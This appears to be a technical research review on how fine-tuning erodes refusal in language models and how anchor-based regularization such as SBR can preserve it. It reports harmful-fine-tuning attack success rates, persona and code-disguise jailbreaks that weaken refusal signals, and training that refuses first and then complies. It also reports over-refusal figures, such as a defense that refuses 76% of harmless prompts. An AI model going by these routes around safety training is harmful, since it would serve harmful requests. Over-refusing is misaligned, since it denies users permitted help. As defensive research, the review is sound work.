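1. **Stored examples collapse more tightly than the rest of their class.** The network sees the same few images over and over and draws them to a point. The smaller the buffer, the tighter the cluster. Hui and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reduced the number of training images.
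2. **Their covariance loses rank.** A handful of nearly identical feature vectors vary in very few directions. The full class still varies in many others.
3. **Many heads fit the stored examples equally well.** Changing the head along a direction in which the stored examples don't vary leaves their scores alone, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer one such head to another.
4. **Their means inflate.** Training pushes the stored examples of different classes apart, so their class means end up farther from the centre than the means of the full classes.

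A small example shows how the third step causes errors. Suppose the stored images of class A are all at $(1, 0)$ and those of class B at $(-1, 0)$. A head with weights $(1, k)$ picks A when $h_1 + k h_2$ is positive. The stored images score 1 and −1 whatever $k$ is, so they can't be used to distinguish heads with different values of $k$. But a class A image outside the buffer, with features $(0.5, 1)$, scores $0.5 + k$, so the head classifies it correctly with $k = 0$ and incorrectly with $k = -1$.

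Inflated means cause a different error. Suppose that on some coordinate an old class has a true mean of 1.5, but its stored images average 3, and a new class has a mean of −1. A boundary halfway between the observed means falls at 1 instead of 0.25, so an image from the old class at 0.8 gets the new label.

To test this account, Lanzillotta and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis, which builds a classifier from class means and a shared covariance matrix. They started with the true statistics of the TinyImageNet features and replaced them piece by piece. Ignoring the covariance reduced accuracy sharply, and taking the means from the buffer reduced it further. When both the means and the covariance came from the buffer, the classifier did worse than the network's own head. Errors in the means and in the covariance therefore both matter, at least for this type of classifier.

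The first step is another reason to measure spread on prompts other than the anchors.

### The replay theorem

Lanzillotta and colleagues also prove that replay with any non-empty buffer preserves some separability. Their measure is a signal-to-noise ratio for two classes with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1, \Sigma_2$:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2)}.$$

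This equals $1/(2V)$, where $V$ is the class-distance normalised variance of Galanti and colleagues.

For training without replay, let $S$ be the space spanned by the centred class means of the current training data. Under collapse, the head's rows span the same space, so movement outside $S$ doesn't change the loss. Soon after each change of task, the means of the old classes had almost no component left in $S$, just like the means of classes the network had never seen. The differences between the old classes lay outside $S$, where, according to the theory, only weight decay changes them, multiplying them by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step for learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$.

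This erosion is slow. The ResNet18 runs on CIFAR-100 used $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, and each task took about 15,600 steps. Even if collapse set in immediately, the part outside $S$ would keep 86% of its length after one more task and 25% after nine.

For replay, the theory treats the features of an old class as a mixture. A share $\pi$ follows the collapsed pattern of the stored examples, and the rest behaves like a class the network has never seen. Let $r = \pi/(1-\pi)$, let $\beta_t$ be the squared length of the class means at step $t$, let $\delta_t$ be the within-class variance of the collapsed part, and let $u_t$ be the squared fraction that survives outside $S$. Up to constant factors, the theorem gives

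$$\mathrm{SNR} \approx \frac{r^2\beta_t + u_t}{r^2\delta_t + \beta_t + u_t}.$$

As training continues, $\delta_t$ and $u_t$ go to zero and the ratio tends to $r^2$, which is positive whenever $\pi$ is.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data, including the buffer, have collapsed, and the head's rows have lined up with the class means.
- Every task has an equal share of each batch.
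- The lengths of the class means grow at similar rates in all tasks.
- The two classes share a head, and the terms in the difference between their means don't happen to cancel.
- The mixture describes old examples correctly, and $\pi$ rises with the size of the buffer.

The proof relies most on its last assumption, that examples outside the buffer partly share the geometry of those inside it. This is what a developer needs to establish about anchors. The proof also has a gap at the step that matters most for anchoring. It shows that training doesn't change the outside component for images in the training set, then applies this result to old images that aren't in the set. The tangent kernel shows that the same weight change can affect those images differently.

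The guarantee is also weak for small buffers. With $\pi = 0.1$, $r^2$ is about 0.012. If the unknown constant were 1, $V$ would be about 40, so the classes would overlap heavily unless their spread lay mostly in harmless directions.

One experiment counts against part of the theory. The formula implies that, without replay, longer class means should make old classes harder to separate. The means grew as the network added classes, apparently because new rows of the head started shorter than the old ones. When Lanzillotta and colleagues gave the new rows the same length as the old, the growth stopped, but forgetting hardly changed.

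### What changes when the readout is frozen

These networks had trainable heads. Freezing the head removes the third step of the explanation, because a frozen head can't end up with a bad fit to the buffer. But the same ambiguity then applies to the layers below it, since many different feature maps would keep the stored examples' features in place while moving those of all other inputs.

In the example above, suppose the head is fixed at $k = 0$ and the stored images stay in place, but later training moves the other A images from $(0.5, 1)$ to $(-0.2, 1)$ and the other B images from $(-0.5, 1)$ to $(-1.2, 1)$. The frozen head now classifies all the moved images as B. A probe with $k = 0.6$ would still classify every image correctly, stored or not, so there is shallow forgetting without deep forgetting. Cao and colleagues report a similar pattern in language models, where harmfulness stays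 linearly decodable while refusal fades.

A frozen readout therefore makes the probe a poor test of whether refusal has survived. A better test is whether unseen prompts stay on the right side of the boundary the model actually uses.

Language models also have less unused feature space than these classifiers in which to retain traces of old tasks. A head with 100 classes spans at most 100 of a ResNet18's 512 feature dimensions, and changes in the others don't affect the loss. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a language model's readout has far more rows than there are feature dimensions, so it can span the whole space. Only the few directions that the readout barely uses offer old traces similar protection.

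### Fixed symmetric heads

Several groups have tried to prevent forgetting by choosing the classifier head before training. They give each class a fixed direction, arrange the directions in the symmetric pattern of neural collapse, and train the features to match them. This is the closest image-classifier equivalent of a frozen readout.

In *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature-Classifier Alignment for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assigned a direction to every class, including those introduced in later sessions. The first session trained the network on a large set of classes with plenty of images. Each later session added a small group of new classes with only a few images each, usually five. After the first session, the researchers froze most of the network and trained only a small projection layer before the head. For each old class they stored one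 vector, the mean of the features entering that layer. The table shows accuracy on all classes after the last session.

| Head and loss | miniImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable head, cross-entropy | 50.0% | 52.1% | 50.4% |
| Fixed head, cross-entropy | 56.7% | 54.4% | 56.8% |
| Fixed head, loss that only pulls features to their own direction | 58.3% | 56.1% | 59.4% |

Fixing the head helped by 2 to 7 points, even though each old class had just one stored vector. Much of the protection came from the frozen layers, though, so the gain is limited evidence for using a single anchor. An old image always reached the projection layer with the same features, so only that layer could change the image's representation.

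Yang and colleagues also prove that the lowest-loss features in every session are fully collapsed onto the fixed head. Their proof treats the features of each session as free variables, with no weights shared between sessions. Under that assumption, training on new classes can't disturb the old ones, so the theorem doesn't address drift.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse*, trained the whole network. They build the head from the class means of the first task and add directions as new classes arrive, shifting the old directions slightly to keep the arrangement symmetric. The loss combines cross-entropy, a term that pulls each image's features towards its class's direction, and a penalty when those features point in a different direction than they did before the current task. The penalty is essentially a readout constraint, except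 that it covers every image in the batch, including new ones, and ignores the features' length.

On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 500 stored images, the full method reached 48.9% accuracy. Replacing the growing head with one fixed for all future classes reduced accuracy to 33.5%. Removing the term that pulls features towards the head's directions reduced it to 23.2%, and removing the penalty on feature movement reduced it to 20.0%. A symmetric target therefore helped little unless something also kept the old features from moving.

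Wang and colleagues attribute part of the fixed head's poor result to crowding, because more directions have to share the same space. But the distance between symmetric unit vectors falls only 5%, from 1.49 for ten vectors to 1.41 for a thousand, so crowding is probably not the main reason. Their other explanation, that randomly chosen directions clash with the features the network naturally learns, looks more plausible. A language model's own readout avoids that problem because it was trained together with the features.

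#### Stored images stay while others drift

Larue (2026), in *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, retrained this model and examined its mistakes. With 200 stored CIFAR-100 images, the final network chose a class from the correct task for almost all of them but for only 42.8% of the test images. Overall test accuracy was 41.7%, so when the network picked the right task, it also picked the right class about 97% of the time.

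Anyone judging the constraint by its anchors, the stored images, would have wrongly concluded that retention was near-perfect. Larue tried to correct the errors by using these images to fit an adjustment to each task's scores, but test accuracy fell to 29.9%.

The head's movement can explain only a small part of the mismatch between the features and the head. According to the formula for expanding the head, the directions of the first ten classes turn by about 17 degrees in total as the head grows from 10 to 100 classes. But Larue estimates the average squared distance between a class's centre and its direction at 1.61, with both scaled to length 1. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2, or an angle of 79 degrees. Freezing the head completely would therefore probably not have helped much.

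Some of the drift was predictable, however. Larue fitted a linear map from the old features to the new ones on images available during training, then used it to update the stored centre of each old class. Scoring test images partly by their distance from these updated centres, adjusted for each class's spread, raised accuracy to 49.7% without retraining the network. The features of old classes evidently shift in partly the same way as those of other images.

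#### A pretrained network with most weights frozen

In *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted a pretrained vision transformer to the first task and froze it. They then trained only a small layer that maps stored class means onto a growing symmetric head. After ten CIFAR-100 tasks, accuracy was 89.3%, close to the 90.8% of a model trained on all classes at once.

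The symmetric head contributed little to the result. Removing it lowered average accuracy over the ten stages from 93.5% to 93.2%. When a strong pretrained network no longer changes, there is little forgetting for the head to prevent.

The experiments suggest that fixed heads work well when the features can hardly move and poorly when the whole network trains without a penalty on movement. LoRA falls in between. It restricts the rank of each update, but it can still change the features at many layers.

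### Protecting features during fine-tuning

Another approach is to reduce the gradient that reaches the features, which is the head's prediction error passed back through the rows of its weight matrix. A new head attached to a pretrained network usually starts with random weights. With ten classes, it gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1, so the error is about 0.9 and is sent back along arbitrary directions. If training first fits the head with the features frozen, the probability might already be 0.95 when the rest of the network starts to learn, which reduces the error to 0.05.

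Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested this two-stage method in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. On familiar kinds of image, ordinary fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than training the head alone across ten datasets, but it was 7 points less accurate on unfamiliar kinds. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones.

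A language model's readout is already fitted, so ordinary fine-tuning starts with this advantage. It helps most when the new data match what the model would have written anyway, which harmful fine-tuning data do not. If the model gives a compliant opening token a probability of 0.01, the error on that token is 0.99, and the features receive nearly the full error signal however well the readout was fitted.

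In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) instead restrain the features directly. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and found that learning one task made it worse at recognising things from other tasks. Penalising the distance between the current and original features of the fine-tuning images, at several layers, substantially reduced this decline. The method needs no stored examples of the abilities it protects.

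Wang and colleagues' results show how effective a penalty on other images can be. They also trained without stored images, so the penalty on feature movement applied only to images from the new task. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Stored images | Choosing among all 100 classes | Choosing among the 10 classes of the right task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3% | 84.6% |
| 200 | 43.0% | 85.6% |
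| 500 | 48.9% | 86.4% |

Storing no images lowered accuracy by less than 2 points when the network only had to choose among the classes in the correct task. Restraining the features of new images, together with the pull towards the head, was almost enough to preserve the distinctions within each task. Accuracy fell much more when the network had to choose among all the classes, and it stayed below 50% even with five stored images per class.

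Refusal depends on the harder kind of choice, because a model still refuses only if its old answer outscores the one that fine-tuning has just promoted. Evidence that the model can still distinguish harmful requests from each other, or from harmless ones, would correspond to the last column and could be just as misleading. A penalty on the fine-tuning data has a further drawback when those data are harmful, because it then works against the training task itself. A developer has to choose between a weak penalty and a model that learns little.

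### Collapse before training and performance afterwards

If collapse predicted how well a network handles later training, a developer could measure it in advance and use it to choose the starting model. This is close to what He and colleagues propose. They adapted the pretrained transformer to the first CIFAR-100 task in six ways and compared the trace ratio, which is lower when classes are tighter, with average accuracy over the whole sequence of tasks.

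| Adaptation to the first task | Trace ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 88.4% |
| Learned prompts at the input only | 0.252 | 88.5% |
| AdaptFormer (small added modules) | 0.132 | 92.2% |
| LoRA | 0.107 | 93.0% |
| Learned prompts at every layer | 0.101 | 93.1% |
| AdaptFormer and prompts at every layer | 0.095 | 93.5% |

The two rankings agree perfectly. But much of the pattern may reflect how well each method adapted the network to CIFAR-100, since better adaptation would both tighten the classes and raise accuracy. The first two methods hardly changed the trace ratio, and accuracy varied by only 1.3 points among the other four.

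Also, the transformer was frozen after the first task, so its features couldn't drift. The table therefore shows how well a representation serves new classes, but not whether tight classes stay together when the weights change, which is the question relevant to anchoring.

Tighter class clusters aren't always better, even when the new task involves new classes. Hui and colleagues' more collapsed networks were held back by the loss of within-class detail. The CIFAR-100 tasks didn't require that detail, because they involved new classes rather than finer divisions of old ones.

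He et al. go further and conclude that forgetting in pretrained models comes from a loss of linear separability. They base this on class means becoming less symmetric as tasks accumulated. But class means can sit at unequal angles and still be easy to separate with a linear classifier. Lanzillotta et al. measured separability directly with probes and found almost no loss in pretrained networks.

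## Finding where refusal is decided before choosing what to hold

In the image experiments, stored examples could stay in place while the rest of their class drifted. Refusal may have the same weakness, depending on how a language model produces it. Holding a few states in place at the end of the prompt should work best if refused prompts lie close together at the final layer, if fine-tuning weakens refusal at or before that layer, and if the first token determines the rest of the answer. Any of these conditions can fail on its own.

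### One refusal direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give the simplest account of refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's hidden states controlled refusal. This direction is roughly the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless prompts. Removing it made a model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

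However, a single direction can separate two classes even when the states within each class are far apart. Suppose every refused prompt scores 5 along this direction and every harmless prompt scores −5, while the other 4,095 coordinates each have a variance of 1. The score separates the classes perfectly, but $V = (4{,}095 + 4{,}095)/(2 \times 10^2) \approx 41$. Two refused prompts typically lie about 90 apart, nine times the distance between the class means. An anchor's margin could therefore match the margins of other refused prompts even though their states are far from its own.

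Later work found more than one refusal direction. In every model tested, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose positive combinations all strengthen refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Each direction came from only 32 prompts of each kind, and sampling noise lowers such cosines. But the directions for safety refusals grouped together, which noise alone would not produce.

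Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or impossible requests. Anchors drawn from harmful requests may therefore do little for other kinds of refusal.

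These directions come from a middle layer, and later layers could still bring the different kinds of refusal together. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports that refused prompts form a tight cluster in a plot of the main directions of variation at Llama-3.1-8B's final layer. As with the plot in *Safety Anchor*, the prompts could differ in directions that the plot doesn't show.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measures clustering with silhouette scores. When a point is closer to its own group than to any other, its score is 1 minus the ratio of its average distance from its own group to its average distance from the nearest other group. Complete collapse gives a score of 1. Grouping states by the task in the prompt gave 0.45 at the best layer, but grouping them by refusal or compliance within a task gave only 0.17. This second grouping is weak and far from collapse, since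 a typical state was about 83% as far from its own group as from the other one.

### Separate signals of harm and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares hidden states at two token positions, the end of the user's request and the end of the chat template. States at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the template cluster by whether the model will refuse. A harmful request that the model accepts therefore lies among the harmless ones at the end of the template.

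To separate the harm signal from the refusal signal, the researchers asked models whether a harmless prompt could cause harm. Moving the models' hidden states along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Moving them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same movement makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

The end of the template is therefore a better place for an anchor than the end of the request. The class around a refusing anchor then contains the prompts the model refuses, which may not include every prompt it should refuse.

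Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the cosine between the harm and refusal directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked around layer 12 and then fell through layers 20 to 28, with the directions nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Part of this separation could come from the token positions, since they took the harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the template. But they found the same separation when they measured both directions on response tokens.

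Near the readout, a state can lose most of its refusal component while keeping its harm component, and some adversarial prompts exploit this. Chua and colleagues found that prompts that gave the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Prompts that disguised a request as code weakened both, and their representations were close to those of harmless prompts. An anchor made from a plainly worded request is unlikely to represent requests disguised as code.

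### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts. They applied the classifiers to 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of requests that models tend to refuse wrongly. In all three models they tested, the classifiers classified these prompts much like harmful ones.

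The two kinds of prompt also overlapped in a plot of the final layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The plot's two directions captured 47% of the variance, so the other 53% might still separate the two kinds. The choice of prompts probably contributes to the overlap too. If states at the end of the template cluster by behaviour, refused harmless prompts should lie near refused harmful ones.

Because of this overlap, a constraint that works perfectly also preserves the model's existing over-refusals. The constraint can also create new ones through gradients that the anchors share with harmless prompts.

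In the earlier example, the training data pushed the anchor 4 units towards compliance and the penalty pushed it back. Suppose a harmless lookalike's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the anchor's, but the data push the lookalike only 2 units towards compliance. The penalty pushes the lookalike back by 3.6 units, so it ends up 1.6 units closer to refusal than it started. If the data don't move the lookalike at all, it ends up 3.6 units closer to refusal, and all of that shift is unwanted.

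In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of existing safety methods, one cut attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 5.5% but made the model refuse 76% of the harmless prompts in the over-refusal test.

### How 100 benign examples weaken refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues tried to locate the damage. They took two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave some copies extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each version on Alpaca. The table shows attack success rates averaged over two runs.

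| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
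| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

With 100 examples, full fine-tuning updated the weights only 25 times. LoRA did far less damage than full fine-tuning with this little data, but much of its advantage disappeared in the Llama models with 5,000 examples.

The full fine-tuning recipe also harmed general ability. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 52.5% after 100 examples, compared with 67.5% with LoRA. The 14-point drop is substantial, though Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as limited compared with the loss of safety. Some of the lost refusals may reflect this wider damage.

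Guo and colleagues used two methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, but attack success in the Llama models still reached 53–71% after fine-tuning on them.

#### Sharpness near the output

To see which weights refusal depends on most, Guo and colleagues measured a quantity they call sharpness. For a harmful prompt $i$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one weight matrix. Over $N$ prompts, the sharpness is

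$$\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(v\cdot g_i)^2.$$

A high value means that a small weight change in one particular direction can strongly affect the probability of refusing.

Guo and colleagues measured sharpness in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer, the sharpness of the feed-forward block's output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on science questions and measured the sharpness of its correct answers, which the same fine-tuning raised by a factor of only 1.2. They conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway near the output that turns information about harm into a refusal.

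The rise in sharpness near the output could be a result of weaker refusal as well as a cause. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the model becomes more certain of that token. With two candidate tokens, it is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the probability of the refusal token falls from 0.98 to 0.933, this factor rises from 0.02 to 0.067 and its square grows about 11-fold, even if nothing else about the network changes. But this effect alone would raise sharpness in every layer, and sharpness fell in the middle layers, so its concentration near the output still needs another explanation.

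#### Refusal logits and transplanted states

Next, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and readout to the states of earlier layers. Before fine-tuning, the highest refusal logit overtook the highest compliance logit in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose with depth, but the compliance logit rose earlier and ended higher. They infer that the refusal signal survived but was outweighed by a stronger compliance signal. This evidence is only suggestive, because if all the logits rise together, a higher refusal logit doesn't indicate a stronger tendency to refuse.

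They also copied states from the original model into the fine-tuned one, a method called activation patching. For the same prompt, they replaced one layer's state at the position that produces the first response token, then let the remaining layers run. Replacing the state had a larger effect at later layers. At the final layer, it restored 96.9% of the lost margin, and the reverse swap removed refusal from the original model.

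The final-layer result was almost guaranteed. If fine-tuning had left the final normalisation and the readout unchanged, the swap would have restored exactly 100% of the margin, wherever the damage began. The experiment confirms that the final state carries the difference in behaviour, but not that the last layer caused that difference.

#### A quick repair

Ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without any training, starting each answer with a fixed apology lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

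Such quick repairs suggest that the models had kept most of what they needed in order to refuse. But Guo and colleagues tested the repaired models on general benchmarks, not on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model that had learned to refuse too much could also reach zero attack success.

### Harm stays readable while refusal fades

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model loses the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 worked solutions to maths, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of harmful test prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

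They then trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden states. One predicted whether a request was harmful, and its accuracy stayed near 0.98 after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy fell at every layer to the level of always guessing the more common outcome.

This means that the states no longer helped the probe predict which requests the model would refuse. The models still weren't refusing at random, since most harmful requests didn't get a harmful answer. The states may have stopped being predictive because the fine-tuned models often reasoned at length before answering, which could make the outcome depend on text they hadn't yet written. Zhu and colleagues found that harmful answers were concentrated in these longer responses.

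The finding may not generalize, since Zhu and colleagues did not find the same loss of safety with preserved reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

Cao and colleagues provide broader evidence. They trained linear probes for harmfulness on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured separation as the gap between a probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. At the end of the request, separation in every fine-tuned version was between 97% and 113% of the original. At the end of the template, the median was 38% for versions that had become more compliant and 87% for the others.

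Separation fell at the end of the template because harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests hardly moved. In the more compliant versions, the gap between the two groups fell to 53% of its original size. The spread grew by a factor of 1.30 because some harmful requests moved much further than others. Those two changes alone would reduce the separation to about $0.53/1.30 = 41\%$ of its original value, close to the observed median.

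The extra spread matters for anchoring because, if all harmful requests had moved by the same amount, holding one might have held them all. The result shows that ordinary fine-tuning moves them by different amounts, but it doesn't show how they would have moved under a readout constraint, since none of these models had one. Cao and colleagues measured the spread along the probes' directions in the second half of the network, excluding the last 5% of layers, so their figures don't cover the state that a readout constraint holds.

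Even near-perfect separation of harmful from harmless requests is weak evidence of what safety training did. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes on three base models without safety training. These probes scored 0.907 to 0.944, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. A simple classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored about 0.84. Much of the information that survives fine-tuning was probably there before the model learned to refuse.

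### Where the change begins

Guo and colleagues place the main damage in the last layer, but other studies detected it earlier. Cao and colleagues found that the more compliant versions began to differ from the rest between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, and by the halfway point in five of the eight models. Zhu and colleagues compared how much fine-tuning changed the states of harmful and harmless prompts. The change specific to harmful prompts peaked in layers 20–26 of 36 in the 3B model and layers 15–19 of 28 in the 7B model. In the last layers of the 7B model, harmless prompts changed more.

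Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples, then transplanted states from the original models into the fine-tuned ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state after layer 15 of 32 was enough to restore at least half of the refusals that a final-layer transplant restored. They replaced the states at every token position and every step of the response, whereas Guo and colleagues replaced only one. Later layers can then still draw on altered states at other positions, which may be why Guo and colleagues recovered less from the middle of the network. The two groups also used different training data and methods.

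A developer can't determine which layers to protect just from knowing where a transplant restores refusal. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples. The model still refused almost nothing, and the point where a transplant restored refusal moved from layer 15 to layers 27–28. Freezing helped when the data contained only a few harmful examples.

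Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-3B. When they penalised movement along a safety direction in layers 20–26, the movement continued in later layers and safety did not recover.

These results favour placing the constraint after every layer that fine-tuning can change, whether the damage starts in the middle layers or the final ones. If the readout is frozen, the final hidden state is one place to do this.

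The transplant experiments that restored refusal don't show that an anchor can represent its class. Each prompt received its own original state, and those states could have been far apart. Refusal can depend on the final state even if the states in a class haven't collapsed toward a single point.

### How much the first token settles

Fine-tuning affects the opening of a response most strongly. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few response tokens, where the original model had assigned the compliant answers the lowest probability and the gradients were therefore largest.

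This supports holding the state that selects the first token, but a refusal often takes several tokens to establish. In the forced-opening experiment, shortening "I apologize, but I cannot" to "I apologize" raised the share of harmful answers from 2.1% to 14.4% in base Llama-2-7B and from 1.0% to 14.1% in base Gemma-7B. When an answer began with a long enough stretch of harmful text, safety-trained models continued it harmfully in more than half of cases.

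An opening refusal doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that trained a model to refuse first and then comply, which defeats protections that cover only the first tokens.

After a model begins a harmful answer, its internal states often still contain the information needed to stop. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal can return during the response even when the prompt had suppressed it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harm becomes easier to detect as a response gets longer, if one inserts the template tokens that normally begin an assistant's turn and reads the states at those tokens. But a readout constraint at the end of the prompt doesn't directly make the model use this later information to refuse.

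#### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, so their first token may reveal little about whether they will refuse. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Most responses to harmful requests began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. The later refusals could therefore disappear even if a constraint preserved that first token on every prompt.

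The start of the response still strongly influences these models. Yang, Yu and colleagues forced them to begin their responses with a safety-related phrase and measured attack success on a set of harmful requests.

| Forced opening | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One token | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| Three tokens | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Eight tokens | 24.6% | 10.5% |

One token removed more than half of the harmful answers, and longer openings were not consistently better.

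They also compared the strength of the refusal signal in these models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. The signals were partly similar while the models processed the prompt, but the reasoning models' signal dropped sharply at the first token they generated. An anchor at the end of the prompt holds the state just before this drop. The drop appears in the next state, which depends on the token just generated, so a developer may need to hold both states.

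Strengthening refusal at that point can increase over-refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues trained a special token to insert there, which cut the 7B model's attack success from 49.2% to 4.8% but raised its over-refusal score from 13.2% to 37.2%. The 8B model's over-refusal score rose less, from 5.2% to 11.6%.

Training can also be designed to move the decision to a later position. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first assesses the user's intent and then writes a token that records its decision. The training's effect spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades.

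For a model like this, the natural state to hold is the one that selects the decision token. That state depends on the assessment the model has just written, so recording it requires fixing both the prompt and the assessment. If fine-tuning changes the assessment, the model may never reach the state that the anchor holds.

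## Choosing anchors and training with the constraint

Ordinary chat models usually show in their first few tokens whether they will refuse, so the state at the end of the prompt is the natural one to constrain. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lu and colleagues presented Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), a training method built around this state. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company runs the training, so it can add a penalty to the loss without reading the data. SBR doesn't protect against someone who downloads a model's weights, because they can leave the penalty out.

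### The procedure

1. Choose a few prompts that the model should refuse. These are the anchors.
2. Run the original model on each anchor and store the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. Eight states of 4,096 numbers take up about 130 kilobytes.
3. Fine-tune as usual, but run the current model on all the anchors at every update. Average the squared distances between their current and stored states, multiply the result by a weight $\lambda$ and add it to the task loss.

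The original model must already refuse harmful requests, because the penalty can only preserve behaviour that exists.

LoRA corrections start at zero, so the penalty should also be zero before the first update. If it isn't, the code may be applying dropout to the anchors, using a different chat template or reading the state at a padding token. Checking that the readout stays frozen is also worthwhile. Lu and colleagues describe it as frozen, but they added LoRA to "all linear layers", and the readout is a linear layer.

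### Results

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with rank-16 LoRA. Each training set had 1,000 examples (700 for AlpacaEval). Of these, 90% came from an ordinary task and 10% paired harmful requests with compliant answers. Training used eight anchors and $\lambda = 50$, and ran for 20 passes over the data. The harmful score is the share of 1,000 new harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, according to a moderation model.

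| Ordinary task | Harmful score without SBR | With SBR | Task accuracy without SBR | With SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 67.8% | 5.8% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| AG News (news topics) | 69.7% | 5.1% | 91.0% | 90.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.1% | 5.6% | 82.8% | 82.6% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 74.2% | 6.2% | 43.9% | 45.8% |
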